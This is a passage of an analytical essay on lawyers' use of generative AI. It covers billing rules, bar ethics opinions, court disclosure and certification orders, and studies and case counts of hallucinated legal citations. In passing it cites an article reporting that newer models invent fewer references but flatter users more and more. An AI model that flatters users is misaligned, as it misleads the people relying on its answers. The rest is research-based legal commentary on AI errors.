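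Browning also argues that a lawyer would be charging an unreasonable fee if she billed for the extra hours it takes to research in bound books or type pleadings on a manual typewriter, and that a lawyer who avoids AI may soon be in the same position. This comparison is more persuasive than the Ontario cases, because Rule 1.5 itself makes the time and labor *required* a factor in judging a fee. But the rule limits what a lawyer may bill, not which tools she may use. She could keep using a typewriter and comply by charging only for the time a word processor would have taken. The comparison also overlooks that AI, unlike a word processor, can invent cases, so the time a lawyer spends verifying its research reduces the time it saves.

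A duty to use AI would more naturally come from the competence rule, but Browning is inconsistent about such a duty in his 2022 article. He writes that failing to use AI "can certainly constitute" a breach of technology competence, and soon after cites another writer's view that AI was not yet the standard of care in any area of practice.

In Opinion 512, the ABA committee called it "conceivable" that lawyers will eventually need generative AI to do certain tasks competently. It thought this would probably take wider acceptance in the profession, a record of reliable results, affordable access and strong client demand. The Texas committee wrote in Opinion 705 that the state's competence rule "almost certainly does not require" generative AI for any particular purpose, but said lawyers should not unnecessarily avoid technology that could save clients significant time and money. Acceptance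 may be the easiest of the ABA's conditions to meet, since the New York City committee wrote in 2024 that lawyers already used generative AI routinely. Reliability is harder to establish while courts are still finding fabricated quotations in briefs.

### Who keeps the saved time?

Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour used to spend six hours on a research question and bill $1,800. With an AI tool, she spends one hour on the research and one hour checking it. If she has agreed to bill by the hour, she may charge for only two hours, or $600, and the client saves the other $1,200.

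The California, ABA and Texas committees do not allow lawyers to charge for hours that AI has saved them, and Florida's likewise prohibits "falsely inflated claims of time". Opinion 512 takes this principle from a 1993 ABA opinion, under which a lawyer who works unusually fast may bill only for the hours she worked. Time spent writing prompts and reviewing the output counts as work.

The hour of checking in the example is part of the job. Under Opinion 512, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, so a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not have to read every contract it later summarizes. She must review the analysis and citations in anything she files in court, and check for misleading arguments and missing controlling authority, because even an unintentional misstatement can involve misrepresentation under the conduct rules. In Opinion 705, the Texas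 committee tells lawyers always to verify AI answers and warns that failing to do so can breach the duty of candor. It also makes them responsible for whether the content is true and serves the client. If checking took five hours instead of one, the lawyer in the example would save no time, and a colleague who did the research by hand in six hours would not have overcharged.

Flat fees are less settled. Under hourly billing, the lawyer in the example earns $600 for research that used to earn her $1,800, so she has little financial reason to adopt the tool. The Florida committee suggests in Opinion 24-1 that lawyers consider flat or contingent fees, so that both lawyer and client benefit from the time saved. A flat fee of $1,200, for example, would save the client $600 compared with the original $1,800 and pay the lawyer twice her usual rate for the two hours.

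The ABA committee is more wary. It warns in Opinion 512 that if AI makes the work much faster, charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable. In support, it cites a Maryland lawyer who charged $1,000 and did little or no work. The comparison is weak because the client in the example receives all the research she paid for. Rule 1.5 also tells lawyers to consider the results, the customary local fee and the lawyer's experience, so hours alone cannot decide whether a fee is reasonable. An unchanged fee of $1,800 would be harder to defend if other local lawyers had lowered theirs.

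### Learning time and tool fees

If the same lawyer first spent three hours learning to use the tool, that time would come to $900 at her usual rate, but she generally could not bill the client for it. The Florida committee tells lawyers not to charge for gaining "minimal competence" in generative AI, advice that Browning reports without comment. In Opinion 512, the ABA committee applies the same principle to any tool that a lawyer will use regularly for clients. It lets a lawyer charge for learning an unfamiliar tool if the client asks for that particular tool and they agree on the charge beforehand. The Texas committee does not address learning time in Opinion 705.

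All three committees generally allow a lawyer to bill a client, without markup, for what a vendor charges to use a tool on that client's case. Opinion 705 compares this to billing for Westlaw and requires the client's agreement. Browning's advice to discuss the expense with the client in advance fits these opinions.

Subscriptions are harder to bill, because a firm that pays a fixed monthly price may not know how much of it belongs to any one case. In Opinion 24-1, the Florida committee tells lawyers who don't know to treat the price as overhead and forbids them to divide it among clients. The ABA committee also treats a tool that works like ordinary office equipment as overhead, but lets a lawyer charge for it if she tells the client in advance. For a tool the firm built itself, the firm and the client may agree on a rate beforehand. Without an agreement, the firm may recover only its direct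 cost and a reasonable share of directly related expenses.

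## Should courts require lawyers to disclose AI use, or should the bar teach them?

The conduct rules make a lawyer responsible for whatever an AI tool contributes to her work. In mid-2023, soon after the first reports about *Mata*, judges began adding their own requirements through standing orders. In *Robot Lawyers*, Browning surveyed more than a dozen court responses and concluded that most courts had chosen the wrong remedy.

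### What the judges ordered

Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in Dallas issued the first such order. Everyone appearing before him, with or without a lawyer, had to file a certificate stating either that generative AI would not draft any part of their filings or that a human would check anything it drafted against print reporters or a traditional legal database. Starr said he would strike filings from anyone who did not submit a certificate.

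Judge Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade was concerned about confidentiality because he believed that AI programs learn from every conversation and cannot distinguish which ones contain secrets. He required lawyers who used AI to draft text to name the program, identify the passages it drafted, and certify that they had not exposed confidential or proprietary information to anyone unauthorized.

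Judge Michael Newman of the Southern District of Ohio banned the use of AI in preparing any filing, though he exempted information from search engines such as Google, Westlaw and LexisNexis. Judge Arun Subramanian in New York allowed AI and required no certificate, but reminded lawyers that they must personally confirm the accuracy of their research.

Judge Roy Ferguson issued the only state-court order in the survey. Filers in his west Texas court had to certify that a Texas lawyer had used traditional sources to verify everything AI contributed. They did not have to name the tool or mark the AI-generated passages.

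In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, proposed a rule for all its cases. Filers would check one of two boxes, stating either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy. The court later dropped the proposal.

### Browning's objections

Browning's main objection to the new certificates is that Rule 11 and its state counterparts already make lawyers vouch for what they sign. He asks whether the certificates are "just a solution in search of a problem". Rule 11 governs federal trial courts, so it would not have applied to the briefs covered by the Fifth Circuit's proposal, but appeals courts have other powers. The Fifth Circuit relied on an appellate rule and its inherent authority when it fined Heather Hersh in *Fletcher* in February 2026. According to the *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*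 (2026) from Vaquill AI, a legal software company, the court regarded existing rules as sufficient.

He also objects that the orders conflict. A lawyer with one case before each of the first three judges would have had to file a certificate for Starr, mark up her text for Vaden, and avoid AI altogether for Newman.

Disclosure is also difficult because a lawyer may not know when she is using generative AI. Browning asks whether she would have to disclose using Grammarly, a writing assistant. Westlaw and LexisNexis now sell tools that write answers as well as find cases, and Newman's order, as Browning quotes it, does not make clear whether his exemption covers them.

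Finally, Browning warns that public disclosure may discourage lawyers from using helpful tools, including those that pose less risk of error. He offers no evidence that this has happened, and adoption has continued. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates, law students who work at firms between terms, said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

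These objections are much stronger against Newman's ban and Vaden's disclosure notice than against Ferguson's certificate. Ferguson asked lawyers to confirm that they had done work already required of them, and they didn't have to tell the court how they had produced the draft. If every court uses the same wording, the only serious objection to an order like that is that it is redundant.

### Are legal research tools free of the risk?

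Browning asked why lawyers should have to disclose their use of the AI features in Westlaw and LexisNexis searches when "there is no risk of fake citations". He was right about a feature that interprets a query and returns documents from a database, because the documents exist. But a tool that writes an answer based on those documents can still misstate or misquote them.

The Stanford study in Browning's conclusion cannot settle the point, because Matthew Dahl and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, not legal tools. The models did better on Supreme Court cases than on federal trial court cases, and they tended to accept false premises in questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives overall error rates from 58 per cent for GPT-4, which Browning leaves out of his account, to 88 per cent for Llama 2.

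Several of the same researchers then tested commercial legal research products in a preregistered study, *Hallucination-Free?*. These products search a legal database and write an answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Some vendors had advertised theirs as free of hallucinations. The researchers found that 17 to 33 per cent of answers misstated the law or cited a source that did not support them. Because this is not a rate of invented cases, it refutes the vendors' advertising more clearly than it refutes Browning's narrower statement about fake citations.

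Both studies are now out of date. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris who tracks hallucination cases, calls *Hallucination-Free?* "a very nice study" but an outdated one in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), and he mocks people who still cite it against vendors. Recent court decisions are better evidence that the risk remains. LLRX reports that in *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a court-appointed lawyer had drafted two briefs with CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. The briefs cited only real cases, but they contained three invented quotations and misstated the holdings of two cases. The Sixth Circuit refused to pay him for the appeal. Browning's claim is consistent with *Farris* if "fake citations" means only fake cases, but a judge who relies on an invented quotation is still misled.

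### What newer tests have found

The most direct test of invented citations comes from Princeton. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models, each once the default in the free version of ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025. They looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the volume and page number led to a case with a different name.

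The rate fell from around 25 per cent for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 per cent for an early version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1. If each brief had 20 citations, there would be on average five bad citations per brief with the GPT-3.5 models, one in every four briefs with GPT-4o, and slightly more than one per brief with GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. The test did not cover misquotations or real cases cited for the wrong point, so total error rates would be higher.

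OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.1 since then, and other evidence suggests that the newest models invent less. A second Stanford group repeated old tests of 50 known model behaviors on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models hardly ever invented references, according to the Russian article *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More* (Gubailovsky, 2026). That finding is not specific to law, where a reference has to match a volume, a page and a court.

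Models may still choose the wrong authority when no right one is available. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models 5,314 passages from court opinions, each citing a case, and asked them to pick which of several holdings the court had attributed to it. In 1,670 passages he removed the correct holding, so the right answer was "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked a holding between 38 and 86 per cent of the time. Most were small, cheap models, and none could look anything up, so a lawyer using a good research product should do better. Still, the result helps explain why courts now see so many real cases cited for propositions they do not support.

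Lawyers have no single, current error rate to rely on. A review of this research, *From Process to Evidence* (2026), found that tests of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that the tests measure different tasks. This supports Browning's advice to learn about the particular tool, but it also means that a course on AI will become outdated as quickly as a standing order that names ChatGPT and Google Bard.

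### What Browning's taskforce recommended

*Robot Lawyers* concludes that guidance from taskforces and ethics bodies is the more prudent approach. "More education, not more regulation, is the key," Browning writes. As chair of TRAIL, he was already working toward this. He asked the Texas bar's continuing-education committee to consider requiring an hour of technology training each year, and the Professional Ethics Committee for an opinion on AI covering competence, confidentiality, supervision, candor and fees.

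The taskforce's *2023-24 Year-End Report* adds several educational projects: a toolkit on the bar's website, presentations for each bar section, a mentoring program, training for judges, and compulsory courses on AI for lawyers in their first five years after the bar exam. It also describes a survey of Texas lawyers in which more than 70 per cent of respondents favored required training in the ethical use of AI. Only 651 of the 20,000 lawyers in the sample replied, and those most interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

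TRAIL's program only partly fits "education, not regulation", because a required course is itself a regulation, although it applies to lawyers' training rather than their filings. The taskforce also asked Texas rule-making committees to consider amending Rule 13 of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure, the state's counterpart to Rule 11. The committees were to examine whether the rule needed language on verifying filings and avoiding hallucinations, and whether judges had adequate remedies. In *Robot Lawyers*, Browning treats more rules as inferior to education, but the taskforce he chaired left room for both.

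Several recommendations produced results. The ethics committee issued Opinion 705. TRAIL had asked for a permanent committee on emerging technology, and one took over its work in June 2025, according to the State Bar of Texas. Lisa Angelo, a privacy and technology lawyer who succeeded Browning as chair for 2024–25, made the toolkit her main project. It includes model policies for law firms, answers to common questions, and guidance on confidentiality and talking to clients. Neither the bar's page nor Angelo's *Charting the Course* (2025) lists a mandatory technology hour among the results.

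Under Angelo, TRAIL renewed the request for an ethics opinion and commented on the draft in a December 2024 letter. The taskforce urged the committee to permit responsible experimentation and avoid broad disclosure duties, which the taskforce thought would slow adoption and burden small firms most. Angelo writes that the final opinion reflected several of these concerns. The letter's reasoning is close to Browning's, although it addressed an ethics opinion rather than court orders.

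### The case for court rules

Bar courses and ethics opinions do not reach people who represent themselves, as Browning concedes in *Robot Lawyers*. He accepts as valid the criticism that disclosure requirements are redundant, but adds that "errant lawyers are not the only concerns of federal judges". He cites three cases in which a litigant had no lawyer: a disability case in New Hampshire, a civil rights suit in New Mexico, and an appeal that the Fifth Circuit dismissed partly because the plaintiff had cited nonexistent cases.

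Rule 11 applies to anyone who signs a federal filing, including people without lawyers, but someone who has never heard of it gets no warning. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* notes that lawyers' conduct rules do not bind such litigants. A certificate that everyone must sign before filing shows each of them the warning. Liu and colleagues found that courts' guides for people without lawyers did not mention AI, and in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* they urge courts to explain the risk, the possible penalties and how to check a case.

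A certificate could also make misconduct easier to prove. In *Mata*, Judge Castel had to infer bad faith from months of evasive conduct. If a lawyer certifies that she has read every case she cites, knowing that she has not, the certificate itself is a lie to the court.

In *Robot Lawyers*, Browning answers that a lawyer's signature already carries this promise and that additional paperwork takes time from her work. That is reasonable for lawyers, who should know what their signatures mean, but it does not help people who represent themselves. Browning raises that problem, but the remedy in his conclusion is guidance for lawyers. TRAIL did more, recommending that the bar publish information for the public on the risks of AI and consider tools to guide people without lawyers.

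The argument is a better case for certificates of accuracy than for disclosure of AI use. If nearly every brief involves AI, disclosure no longer helps a judge decide which briefs to check. A certificate that the citations are real is useful whatever software the filer used. The filer must be able to look them up, though, which is harder without a Westlaw subscription. Free Law Project, the nonprofit Hicks writes for, offers a free lookup that shows whether a case exists.

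Courts have not settled on either approach. The Northern District of Texas, where Starr sits, has adopted a district-wide disclosure rule, which at least answers Browning's complaint about judges in the same courthouse having different requirements. The Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from that district, has no such rule. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit issued a narrower order in *Lnu v. Blanche* after two lawyers filed briefs with nonexistent cases, requiring their firm to certify its AI use and citation checks for two years. According to Demir, Texas has proposed requiring people who sign filings to vouch that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The California bar has proposed adding a duty to verify authorities to its candor rule. The Texas proposal addresses the question TRAIL raised about Rule 13, and it avoids most of Browning's objections because it applies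 whether or not AI was used.

### What the case counts can and cannot show

Most counts of these cases come from Charlotin's database. The table gives the American cases by year, as Langham (2026) reported them for the Maryland bar in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*. The 2024 figure for lawyers comes from Vaquill AI's count of the same database. Judges and expert witnesses account for the few remaining cases in 2025 and 2026.

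| Year | US cases | Self-represented litigants | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | not given | not given |
| 2024 | 37 | not given | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 308 | 208 |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | 405 | 256 |

Vaquill AI counted 361 lawyer cases for 2026 up to 10 October. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) reports that the database listed 239 American cases involving lawyers when the Fifth Circuit cited it in *Fletcher* in February.

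The number of logged cases fell over the first three quarters of 2026, which the annual totals don't show. Charlotin logged 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. He had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, but the quarter was unfinished and decisions can take time to reach him. He attributes the decline largely to better AI and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

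Charlotin regards hallucinations as mostly a technical problem, while Browning regards filing them as a professional one, and both can be right. Better models reduce the number of invented cases that reach a judge, even if lawyers check no more carefully than before. So a drop in that number would not prove that lawyers had learned anything, and the earlier rise did not prove that education had failed.

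The counts have other limits. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he tracks only decisions that deal with fake citations. The database therefore omits fabricated cases that nobody notices, and judges who have read about *Mata* are more likely to notice them. He also started the database in April 2025, so it may have missed more of the earlier cases. Most importantly, the counts are not adjusted for how many lawyers use AI. If twice as many use it, the number of bad filings can rise even as the average user becomes more careful.

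Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants is more informative, because bar education reaches only the lawyers. If it were working well, we might expect lawyers' share of the cases to shrink, but it only fell from 40 per cent in 2025 to 38 per cent in the first seven months of 2026. That is mildly discouraging for Browning, though the two groups may have adopted AI at different speeds, and judges may treat them differently. For instance, New York judges have not imposed large fines on non-lawyers who cite fake cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

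Standing orders are no easier to evaluate. Judges who have encountered fake cases may be the most likely to issue an order, and their orders make everyone in the courtroom more alert, so a court with a strict rule could report more fake cases than a court without one. Oliver Roberts has proposed that courts report every AI-related sanction to the federal judiciary's central office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). That would make the record of sanctions more complete, but it would still omit errors that nobody caught. A fair test would be to check every citation in random samples of filings from similar courts, before and after one of them began requiring a certificate or its lawyers took a required course.
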